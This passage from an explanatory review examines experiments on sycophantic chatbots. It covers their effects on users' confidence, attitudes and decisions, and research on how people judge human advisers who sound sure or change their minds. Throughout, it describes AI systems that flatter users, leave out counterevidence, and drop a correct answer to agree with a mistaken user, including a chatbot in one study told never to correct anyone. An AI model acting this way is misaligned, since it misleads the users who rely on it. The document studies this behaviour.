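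Participants who talked to an agreeable chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, which is much the same mistake the Bayesian user makes. If winning an argument with an assistant also raises users' self-ratings, a false concession could make them more willing to insist on their next mistaken correction, but nobody seems to have tested this.

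Results for the standard chatbot, the one most people use, are less alarming. Rathje and colleagues had expected it to make attitudes more extreme, but Iyer reports that GPT-4o without instructions did not do so to a significant degree. Conlon and Schwardmann later read the Rathje paper as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. That is a fair summary but slightly too strong. Only the first two of the three experiments included a standard chatbot. A chatbot told to agree moved extremity by less than three points, so an effect half that size from a standard one could easily have gone undetected.

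The result still fits poorly with the one from the number puzzle, where an unmodified chatbot did no better than one told to confirm guesses. Differences between the two tasks may explain some of this. In the puzzle, the user offers a theory and waits for examples, and the easiest examples to produce are ones that fit the theory. A standard chatbot asked about gun control will often present both sides. A dispute over the seasons is probably more like the puzzle, because the user proposes a specific answer and the assistant has to respond to it.

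No position on gun control is false in the way the distance theory is, so these experiments resemble a false concession less than the puzzle does. Participants became more certain of their views, but the experiments could not test whether the added certainty was justified.

### Personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined a related question about quarrels in three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others vote on who was to blame. Voters had blamed that person in all four, but participants didn't know this. They read an AI reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or sided with the voters. In the third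 experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either took their side or didn't.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings between participants whose AI endorsed them and those whose AI disapproved.

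| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The October 2025 preprint covered only 1,604 people because it lacked the experiment with the human and AI labels. The estimates for the two experiments in both versions are the same, except that the preprint omits the minus sign from the live-chat effect on repair, even though the confidence interval next to it is entirely negative.

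A full-point difference on a seven-point scale after one conversation about a real conflict is large compared with the political results. The even larger figures for imagined conflicts deserve less weight, because those participants had nothing at stake and knew only what they had just read, so the AI's reply made up much of their information. People who had lived through a conflict could check the AI's opinion against their own memories, and the effect on them was about half as large as in the experiment with warm and machine-like replies.

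Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed the effect on these judgments. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective responded more strongly to being endorsed. In letters to the other person, 75% of those whose AI had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had endorsed them.

It is hard to say whether the endorsed belief was false. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had judged the person to be at fault, which is a reasonable standard but not an established fact. The live chats had no standard for who was at fault. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately steered people towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly so that their minds could change. Some participants who became more convinced that they were in the right may have been correct.

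Cheng and colleagues also found that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The chatbots in the other experiments left things out too. The agreeable political chatbots changed attitudes by supplying facts on only one side, and the unmodified puzzle chatbot seems to have harmed users by omitting examples that would have disproved their guess. If omission causes most of the harm, a false concession might do less harm than agreement from the start, because the user has already heard the correct explanation (in the seasons example, the tilt).

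All these results come from ratings that people gave within minutes of a short exchange. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* makes this point about the conflict study, and it also applies to the puzzle. A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did look at longer use and reports five studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. But the finding in its title is about how people experience other people over time. It is unknown how long people stay more confident in a false belief after an assistant endorses it.

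### Surer than whom?

The largest effects come from comparing an assistant that agreed with one that disagreed. In the live chats about real conflicts, the published percentages imply an average rating of about 5.2 out of 7 for people whose AI endorsed them and about 4.2 for people whose AI disapproved. Agreement could have raised ratings, disapproval could have lowered them, or both, because the data don't show how people would have answered if they had recalled the same conflict without using a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also object that the design can't identify the effect of using AI compared with deciding without it.

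Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval when they tried them. This may be a finding in its own right, since it suggests that users hear agreement in anything short of an objection. But the study could still have included a group that used no AI and only recalled the conflict and filled in the ratings.

The number puzzle has a better comparison for some purposes, because one group saw random examples that didn't depend on what the participant believed. That group shows what people could have learned from an impartial source. But an AI presented the examples in all five groups. People left alone with 2-4-6 for five minutes might also have become five points more confident, in which case the unmodified chatbot's effect on confidence would be zero.

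Rathje and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of agreement from the effect of disagreement. Their control group talked to an AI about pets, which is a fair stand-in for not discussing gun control at all. Compared with that group, the agreeable and challenging chatbots shifted the extremity of people's views by similar amounts in opposite directions, and agreement accounted for a little over half of the five-point gap between them. If the effect in the conflict study divided the same way, endorsement would have made people feel about half a point more in the right, instead of a full point. There is no particular reason to expect the same split, though, and Naveed and Fain give some reason to think that disagreement matters a good deal, since users of their accuracy-first assistant were more likely to lose confidence than users of the standard one.

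The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing whether an assistant should give way or hold firm needs to know how much the two responses differ in their effect on the user, so the disapproving AI in the conflict study is a sensible comparison. A person deciding whether to consult an assistant at all needs to know how they would have fared without it. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared users with people who had no chat, an ordinary and measurably sycophantic chatbot made its users more confident, but also more accurate on questions with a right answer.

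## When does an agreeable assistant still improve people's decisions?

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 to find out how people would have decided without a chatbot. Each person faced ten decisions, picked at random from a set of thirty. Some had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. The tasks came from an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not choose ones that favoured a particular result.

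After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. For three or four of the ten tasks, they then decided straight away. For the others, they first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, starting from a ready-made message that stated their leaning. In about half of the chats, the chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant. In the rest, it had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

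### The gap between people who lean opposite ways

In one task, a marble is drawn from one of two bags. 60% of the marbles in the Red Bag are red, compared with 40% in the Blue Bag, and the Blue Bag is twice as likely to be chosen. The marble is red, and participants estimate the chance that it came from the Red Bag. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 2 for the Red Bag by the likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%.

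Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards blue say 25% on average and people who lean towards red say 65%. Conlon and Schwardmann call this 40-point gap polarisation. If a chat moves the averages to 30% and 60%, the gap shrinks to 30 points and both groups get closer to the truth. But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. If the blue group had started at 43%, moving it towards the red group would have made it less accurate. The researchers therefore measured accuracy separately, on the seven tasks with a right answer.

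Each gap is measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat, so that the tasks can be combined. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth, and the two sides moved by similar amounts.

It did this while favouring the user's side. Another language model counted 63% more arguments in the transcripts for the side the user leaned towards than against it. Human raters agreed with that model's coding 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

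| Compared with no chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap in choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Size of errors, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 or −0.10, depending on the statistical model |
| Certainty about the exact choice, tasks with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the exact choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
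| Gap in confidence that the right choice lay on the side first favoured | −0.05 (could be chance) | +0.12 |

All rows but the first are in standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of those results were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. The gap widened significantly by the same standard in only one task, putting a price on two bags of coffee.

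The 0.22 figure is probably a little too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and most people who lean towards an option end up choosing it, so any change of mind, even a careless one, narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with people's certainty about them, the narrowing fell to 0.13. Participants also knew that engaged, on-topic conversations could earn them a bonus, so they may have read the replies more carefully than most users do.

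The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and about two thirds favoured that leaning less than the experiment's ordinary chatbot did, so the chatbot was not unusually restrained.

### What experts and users thought

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI sycophancy and decision-making*, described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the result. Of these, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming that it was, 82.3% predicted that it would push people further apart. It narrowed the gap between them instead, and only 10.0% had predicted a narrowing that large. The researchers can't have seen the published result, because the survey's registered closing date was 15 April, a month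 before the date on the paper.

The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less. Most of the experts who did predict a narrowing expected the opposite, because they thought flattery would backfire. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the sycophantic chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy itself would push them apart.

Users didn't prefer the extra sycophancy either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny compared with switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, which raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points. Because the ordinary chatbot already flattered people, the comparison can't show whether users would accept an assistant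 that held firm. In the political experiments, people preferred the agreeable chatbot to one that challenged them.

Harm could still be common outside the experiment if people mainly sought help where chatbots do the most damage. Before each of the first nine decisions, participants were therefore asked whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one. They chose to discuss complex tasks and tasks with a right answer more often, but no more often on tasks where the chat pushed them further towards their leaning. Frequent users benefited more, if anything, as the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among everyone else.

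### Does useful information explain the result?

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot's replies contained enough useful information to outweigh their bias. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked reasons for going the other way, so a single opposing argument may be new to them even if three supporting ones may repeat what they had already thought of.

One of their transcripts shows how this could work. Three people each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 20% before they split it equally. A participant who leaned towards contributing little asked the ordinary chatbot for advice. It sympathised, but also worked out that each dollar contributed returns only 40 cents to the giver, and that everyone would end up with $3.60 if all three gave everything. It suggested a moderate amount, and the participant gave $1.61. Another participant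 with the same leaning gave nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot praised their instincts and did no arithmetic. Because the researchers chose these two conversations as illustrations, we can't tell from them how often this happens.

The accuracy result is better evidence, since flattery alone gives people no reason to move closer to a correct tax bill. Extra thinking time alone probably doesn't explain it. People in the no-chat condition didn't have to wait three minutes before deciding, but the more sycophantic chats lasted just as long as the others and didn't narrow the gap. The balance of arguments also predicted people's choices better than ratings of how flattering or agreeable the chatbot was. That fits *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, where facts moved people more than validation did.

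The rise in certainty, which Conlon and Schwardmann also treat as a sign that people were learning, is weak evidence of it. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much as the ordinary one, and significantly more on tasks without a right answer, yet it seems to have improved accuracy less. People can evidently become surer of a choice without learning much about it. The case that the chatbots gave people useful information therefore rests mostly on the accuracy result, which is modest and comes from seven tasks.

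The information also has to be able to count against what the user believes; being true isn't enough. In the number puzzle from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 8-10-12 was a true example of the hidden rule but nearly useless to someone who had guessed "increases by 2", because it fitted both the rule and the guess.

### Why true facts help some users more than others

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that reports only true facts must sometimes contradict a mistaken user, even if it is fully sycophantic. Each round, it chooses between two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In 36% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6), both facts point to the truth, so the chatbot has none that supports the user's mistake. If the user voices the true opinion, the chatbot can support it in 84% of rounds, all except those where both facts mislead (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%).

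Suppose the seasons user is 60% sure that distance explains the seasons and voices that theory 60% of the time. They will hear a fact favouring tilt in 0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 84% = 55% of rounds. Since each fact shifts the odds by the same factor, they will tend to drift towards the right answer. A user who is 80% sure of distance hears facts favouring tilt in only 46% of rounds, and tends to drift towards the wrong one. The direction of drift changes when the user is about 71% sure of distance.

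| User's confidence in distance | Rounds in which the chatbot reports a fact favouring tilt | Usual direction of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | Towards tilt |
| 60% | 55% | Towards tilt |
| 71% | 50% | Neither |
| 80% | 46% | Towards distance |
| Any level, but always argues for distance | 36% | Towards distance |

These figures assume that the chatbot is sycophantic in every round and the user doesn't suspect it. The last row most resembles a dispute. A user who keeps insisting on distance never gives the chatbot a reason to support tilt, so the facts they hear favour distance almost two to one, however unsure they were at first. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only stated a leaning, and many probably held it weakly.

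### Why other studies find harm

An agreeable assistant can be worse than a critical one and still be better than no assistant. Neither the live conflict study from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* nor the number puzzle can rule this out, because neither had a group that used no AI. In their work on longer use, Ibrahim and colleagues compared their agreeable AI with a neutral one, because being challenged may have effects of its own.

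The choice of comparison can't explain everything, because the agreeable political chatbot made attitudes more extreme even compared with a chat about pets. But that chatbot was told to affirm people's views. The standard version had no clear effect, which is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's result for an ordinary chatbot.

Findings also depend on what researchers measure. Studies that find harm usually ask people how certain they are, or how strongly they feel that they were in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns what people chose, often with money at stake. The last row of their results suggests that a chatbot can change people's confidence without changing their choices. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot left the gap in choices about the same but widened the gap in confidence by 0.12. People became surer that the right choice lay on the side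 they had first favoured, even though their choices moved no further in that direction. This result, reported in the paper's appendix, is the one that most resembles the harm in other studies.

The type of decision may matter too, though the evidence is thinner. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.07 on moral tasks, which could be chance, compared with 0.16 on the other tasks. The difference between the two could also be chance. Splitting $3 with a stranger is also very different from deciding whether to apologise to a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a person's identity or self-image is involved, and losing an argument about the seasons probably affects a person's self-image a little.

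### What a false concession takes away

In this experiment, the user stated a leaning and the assistant then added information. In a false concession, the assistant gives useful information first, the user rejects it, and the assistant takes it back. No participant was disputing an answer the assistant had already given, and the assistant had no instruction to withdraw its arguments when a user objected.

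If the ordinary chatbot helped by providing useful information, replies without any should not help. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, across tasks and versions of the chatbot, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with a gap about 0.011 standard deviations wider. As a rough estimate, the benefit would disappear if the share of supporting arguments rose from the ordinary chatbot's 62% to about 82%. An assistant that offered only supporting arguments would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations, nearly as much as the ordinary chatbot narrowed it. That projection goes well beyond the averages the researchers tested, and it relies on whole conversations, which users help to steer. Counting only the chatbot's first reply gives a slope of 0.007, and therefore a smaller projected harm.

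The seasons user has still read the correct explanation, which stays on the screen after the assistant concedes, so the conversation as a whole includes both sides. But the assistant has now called its only argument against the user's view a mistake, and a user who believes this has little reason to keep considering that argument. The experiment can't show how much an argument still helps after the assistant retracts it.

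A softer reply might keep more of the benefit. The assistant could agree that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies, and add that Australia has its summer in December. That would sound agreeable but still give the user a fact that the distance theory can't explain. In Alnasser and colleagues' survey, models softened a disputed claim slightly more often than they abandoned it, so replies of this kind may be fairly common. Whether they help would depend on what information they keep. A reply like "There are several factors" is polite but gives the user nothing to test the theory against.

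## How do people judge human advisers who sound sure or change their minds?

A false concession also affects how users see the assistant. The seasons user sees the assistant state an answer firmly, then drop it and apologize. No published experiment appears to have shown people a human adviser doing all of this after giving a correct answer. But psychologists and economists have studied parts of the sequence: how sure an adviser sounds, how often they agree, and whether they stick to an answer.

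### Measuring the pull of advice

Much of this research uses the judge-adviser experiment. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person receiving advice (the judge) moves as a share of the distance to the adviser's answer:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Suppose a judge guesses from a photograph that someone weighs 150 pounds, the adviser says 170, and the judge settles on 165. The judge has moved 15 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. Because the formula uses absolute values, a judge who moved away from the advice, down to 135, would also score 0.75.

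After a false concession, the formula would divide by zero, because the assistant's new answer is the same as the user's. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, measured how much the judge's confidence changes after the advice, and this measure still works when the two answers match.

### Sounding sure

When people know nothing else about an adviser, they tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

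Trusting people who sound sure is often sensible, since they are right more often in many settings, though the link can be weak. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied advisers' confidence and accuracy separately. In two studies, with 184 and 377 people, participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser then named a ten-pound range and gave a percentage for how likely it was to contain the true weight. Sure advisers gave about 95% on average, and unsure ones about 30%. Accurate advisers were right on five photographs in a row, and inaccurate ones were wrong on all five.

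In the second study, some participants never learned the true weights, and they couldn't tell the accurate advisers from the inaccurate ones. The weight of advice was 0.93 for advisers who sounded sure and 0.60 for those who sounded unsure, whether or not the advice was right. Other participants could give up a ticket in a prize draw to learn how accurate the adviser was on the next photograph. When the adviser sounded unsure, 53% of them gave up a ticket at least once, compared with 35% when the adviser sounded sure. If chatbots have the same effect, an emphatic "You're absolutely right" could make the seasons user less likely to look the answer up.

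Sounding confident hurts an adviser's credibility once people learn that the adviser was wrong. The table shows how credible participants found each adviser, out of 5, after getting free feedback on five photographs. In the first study, participants gave these ratings only after seeing five more photographs, for which the advice was always right but they got no feedback.

| Adviser | First study | Second study |
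|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and sure | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had already found this pattern with witnesses. In one experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. According to The Psychologist, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible, even though neither mistake was about the accident. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about it, and then judge a source's credibility by whether its beliefs were justified.

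The seasons user's only evidence of a mistake is the assistant's apology. The tilt answer was correct, but the apology gives the user reason to count it as a confident error. If the ratings from the second study applied, the assistant's rating would drop from 4.41 to 2.39 if it had sounded sure about the tilt, and from 4.27 to 2.98 if it had sounded unsure. The real drops would probably be smaller, because the advisers in that study were wrong five times in a row. People may also judge an adviser who admits a mistake less harshly than one whose mistake is revealed by an experimenter.

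A less credible adviser can still influence people. In the second study, participants with free feedback gave inaccurate advisers' advice an average weight of 0.53, although this may include some movement away from the advice. Credibility ratings were only loosely related to the weight participants gave advice, with correlations of 0.44 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. So a user could think less of the assistant after a false concession and still become more confident that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons.

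### Uncertain answers and unsure advisers

An adviser can say that an outcome is uncertain without seeming to doubt their own judgment. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested these two kinds of doubt separately in 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of sports games with the help of advice based on betting markets, so the advice was always good. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but", while others left this out. The studies separately varied whether the adviser named a winner outright or gave a probability, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win.

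Participants thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure, but they rated forecasts that gave a percentage at least as highly as forecasts that only named a winner. However, participants marked down confident-sounding advisers who used the word "probably", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). When participants had to choose between an adviser who named winners outright and one who gave approximate percentages, more than 80% chose the one who gave percentages, according to figures quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

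Later studies found similar results. In nearly all of their studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were at least somewhat more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser's included a confidence interval. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. It also finds that advisers can seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence falls.

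An assistant would mislead people if it gave a 57% chance that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, because that isn't uncertain like the outcome of a baseball game. But it could agree with the true part of the objection, that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies, without casting doubt on its own answer. In a false concession, the assistant does roughly the opposite, casting doubt on its own judgment and then stating a wrong answer as though it were certain.

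### Trusting advisers who agree

People who can't check an adviser's answers can still notice how often the adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung tested how well this works. They briefly showed participants two boxes of dots and asked which held more. Participants answered, said how sure they were, heard one of four virtual advisers, and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

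In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' answers didn't depend on the participants'. Participants trusted accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and feedback made no reliable difference. Agreement is a useful clue to accuracy here, because two people who are usually right will usually agree.

In the second experiment, with another 46 people, the researchers separated agreement from accuracy. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often each adviser agreed with the participant in ten typical encounters. The participant's first answer was right in seven of these and wrong in three. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

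| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Chance the participant is right if the adviser agrees | Chance the participant is right if the adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 81% | 25% |
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 92% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 69% | 75% |
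| 60% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 75% | 63% |

Agreement from the adviser who is 80% accurate but often disagrees should raise a participant's confidence from 70% to 92%. The inaccurate but agreeable adviser agrees slightly more often when the participant is wrong, so that adviser's agreement should lower confidence from 70% to 69%.

Participants without feedback trusted the agreeable advisers more, and their trust ratings did not reflect accuracy. Their changes in confidence reflected accuracy somewhat, but agreement had a larger effect. Even participants who got feedback gave agreeable advisers some extra trust. Unless the seasons user looks up the answer, they have no feedback either, and may trust the assistant more for changing its answer to agree with them.

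### Changing an answer

People also treat consistency as a sign of skill. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, gave 64 people a minute each to look at two texts and estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in them. Everyone knew the two texts contained the same number of e's. Another 32 people then each chose one of two estimators for a similar task, and earned more if the person they picked did well. They knew only how far apart each estimator's two answers had been, and 75% picked the more consistent estimator.

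They had some reason to, because in a control group of 72 people who were not competing for selection, those who gave more consistent answers were also more accurate. But estimators who were competing kept their answers much closer together, with an average gap of 17 compared with 54 in the control group, and their consistency no longer predicted their accuracy. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, a later paper on the same idea, also concludes that people act consistently because others value it. Similarly, if developers trained assistants to defend every answer, an assistant's firmness would stop being a sign of knowledge.

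Falk and Zimmermann use a simple model to explain why people stick to answers they doubt. Suppose a share α of people know the right answer and the rest guess. Being right is worth 1, and β measures how much people care about looking knowledgeable. After seeing new evidence, a guesser thinks their first answer has a probability *l* of being right, where *l* is at most one half. Switching raises the expected payoff from being right by 1 − 2*l*. But if everyone else sticks to their answers, switching shows that the guesser didn't know, which lowers their payoff by αβ. The guesser therefore keeps the first answer whenever αβ is at least 1 − 2*l*. If half the population knows the answer and the guesser gives the first answer a 30% chance, the guesser keeps it when β is 0.8 or more.

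The same pressure applies to the user. In another of their experiments, 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl and learned the average guess of an earlier group, which was fairly close to the truth. Those who had already given the experimenter an estimate used this information less than those who hadn't. A user who has told an assistant that distance from the Sun causes the seasons has also taken a position, although changing it may be less embarrassing in front of a chatbot than in front of an experimenter.

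An adviser who never changes their mind can also make a poor impression. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) analysed 84 pitches by entrepreneurs to a panel of investors, who sometimes presented facts that contradicted what the entrepreneurs had said. Only 20 entrepreneurs backed down, but they were roughly three times as likely to reach the final as those who didn't. The paper gives the figure as 5.87 times, but that is an odds ratio. Since 22 entrepreneurs advanced in total, it implies that about 11 of the 20 who backed down got through, compared with 11 of the 64 who didn't. Those who backed down may have advanced more often partly because they had better businesses or were quicker to see a good point.

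In the experiments that followed, participants read about an entrepreneur who either accepted or resisted factual evidence of a flaw in the business plan. They saw people who refused to back down as confident but unintelligent, and this low opinion of their intelligence counted against them in decisions about investing and hiring. One reason for caution is that Francesca Gino co-wrote the paper. *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) presents evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. Gino denies the allegations. The paper on backing down is not one of those four, and its data are available online.

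### Giving way to evidence or to pressure

The reason an adviser changes position should strongly affect how people judge the adviser. John and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Cialdini, Braver and Lewis in which observers watched one person try to change another's opinion on a matter of taste. Observers thought people who resisted were more intelligent than people who gave in. John and colleagues found the same for matters of opinion, but on matters of fact, backing down made a person seem more intelligent.

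That comparison changes the subject of the dispute, so it doesn't show whether people judge an adviser who yields to evidence differently from one who yields to pressure in a factual dispute. No published experiment appears to test this. An experiment could do so by keeping the question and the reversal the same and varying only whether the other person gave a sound reason, an unsound one or none.

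This distinction is especially hard to apply to a false concession, because the user and an informed bystander would classify it differently. The user thinks the Earth's distance from the Sun is a fact that refutes the tilt explanation of the seasons. A bystander who understands the seasons sees the assistant give in to an error. The bystander would probably think less of the assistant, while the user might admire its willingness to listen.

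### What a user might conclude from a concession

This research supports conflicting predictions about the assistant's reputation. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people judge an adviser by how well the adviser's answers match the ones they already feel sure of. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer would give an adviser who disagrees only a 20% chance of being right. If the seasons user scores the assistant this way and is 60% sure the answer is distance, the assistant would get 40% for saying "tilt" and 60% for saying "distance", or an average of 50% if it gives both answers.

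| Assistant's behaviour | Average score from a user 60% sure of distance | Average score from a user 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees from the start | 60% | 95% |
| Gives the tilt answer, then concedes | 50% | 50% |
| Holds firm on the tilt | 40% | 5% |

By this reasoning, users who judge the assistant by how close its answer is to their own will always prefer it to concede rather than hold firm, and more strongly the surer they are. If users instead behave like the choosers in Falk and Zimmermann's study, they will rank the assistant that changes its answer last. But unlike the user in the seasons example, those choosers had no view of their own about the right answer.

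A user is likely to see a concession as open-mindedness if they think they gave a good factual reason and if the reply addresses it. It will probably look more like incompetence if the user gave no reason or the assistant had sounded very sure of its first answer. It would probably look even worse if the assistant changed its answer again when the user doubted it a second time.

Users may also take the concession as proof that they are right. A careful reasoner would first consider how readily the assistant gives in to people who are wrong, but users may not, since Sah and colleagues' participants were still influenced by advisers they had rated poorly. Spurious consensus can also make people more confident even when they know that the agreement isn't independent.

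### From human advisers to chatbots

The November 2025 experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* tested whether an AI's confidence and level of detail affect people in the same way. Its 304 American participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI's reply to each, and judged them again. Each reply came in hedged, plain and emphatic versions, with either little or a lot of supporting detail. Hedged replies used phrases such as "It is not clear", and emphatic ones used words such as "Undoubtedly". Detailed replies cited at least two sources and included more facts and statistics.

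| Wording of the AI's reply | Average movement towards the AI's position | Share of judgments that moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 23% |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 18% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17% |

Hedging weakened the AI's influence, much as "I am not sure" hurt the human advisers' ratings. But the hedges mixed doubts about the AI's own knowledge with doubts about the question, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept an uncertain answer from a confident AI, as they did from human forecasters. Emphatic wording did no better than plain wording, which the confidence heuristic wouldn't predict. Compared with hedged replies, only plain ones made people significantly more likely to switch sides. The gap between plain and emphatic wording (15.6 versus 13.2) is less certain because the researchers compared each style only with hedging.

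Detail made people more likely to switch sides and moved their beliefs further towards the AI's position. On the factual claims, the AI was always right, so this helped participants, and the share of claims they judged correctly rose from 63% to 80%. In a false concession, the same kind of detail would support a wrong answer. A calm paragraph about the Earth's orbit, with a figure or two, might therefore strengthen the distance theory more than an effusive apology would.

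The AI in this experiment replied once to each claim and never took anything back, so the results can't show how people weigh a confident second answer against a confident first one. They do suggest that unsure users are the most easily swayed, since beliefs moved furthest among people who started within 25 points of the middle of the scale. A user who is 60% sure that distance causes the seasons would fall in that range.

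## Do users trust an assistant more when it gives way or when it holds firm?

Experiments with chatbots give conflicting answers to this question, as the research on human advisers did, but partly because they compared different things. People lost trust in a chatbot that always agreed with them, but they also gave lower ratings to one that held firm. Agreement can also look insincere when it comes with praise. None of these experiments included a false concession.

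### A chatbot that agreed about everything

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants wrote down their own answer, consulted a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a custom version that Carro had instructed to praise and agree with users enthusiastically and never to correct them, even on matters of fact. If a participant guessed that Napoleon died in October, the custom version was supposed to agree, although he died in May.

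Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question. For the other two, they could use it again or rely on their own knowledge, but they could not search the web, open a book or ask anyone else. After each question, Carro showed the correct answer to only half of each group, who could then see whether the chatbot had misled them.

Carro judged trust partly by what people did, which measures reliance rather than trust. Participants counted as trusting the chatbot if they asked it the question and then followed its reply. Of the 50 people using standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) did this on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) using the agreeable version.

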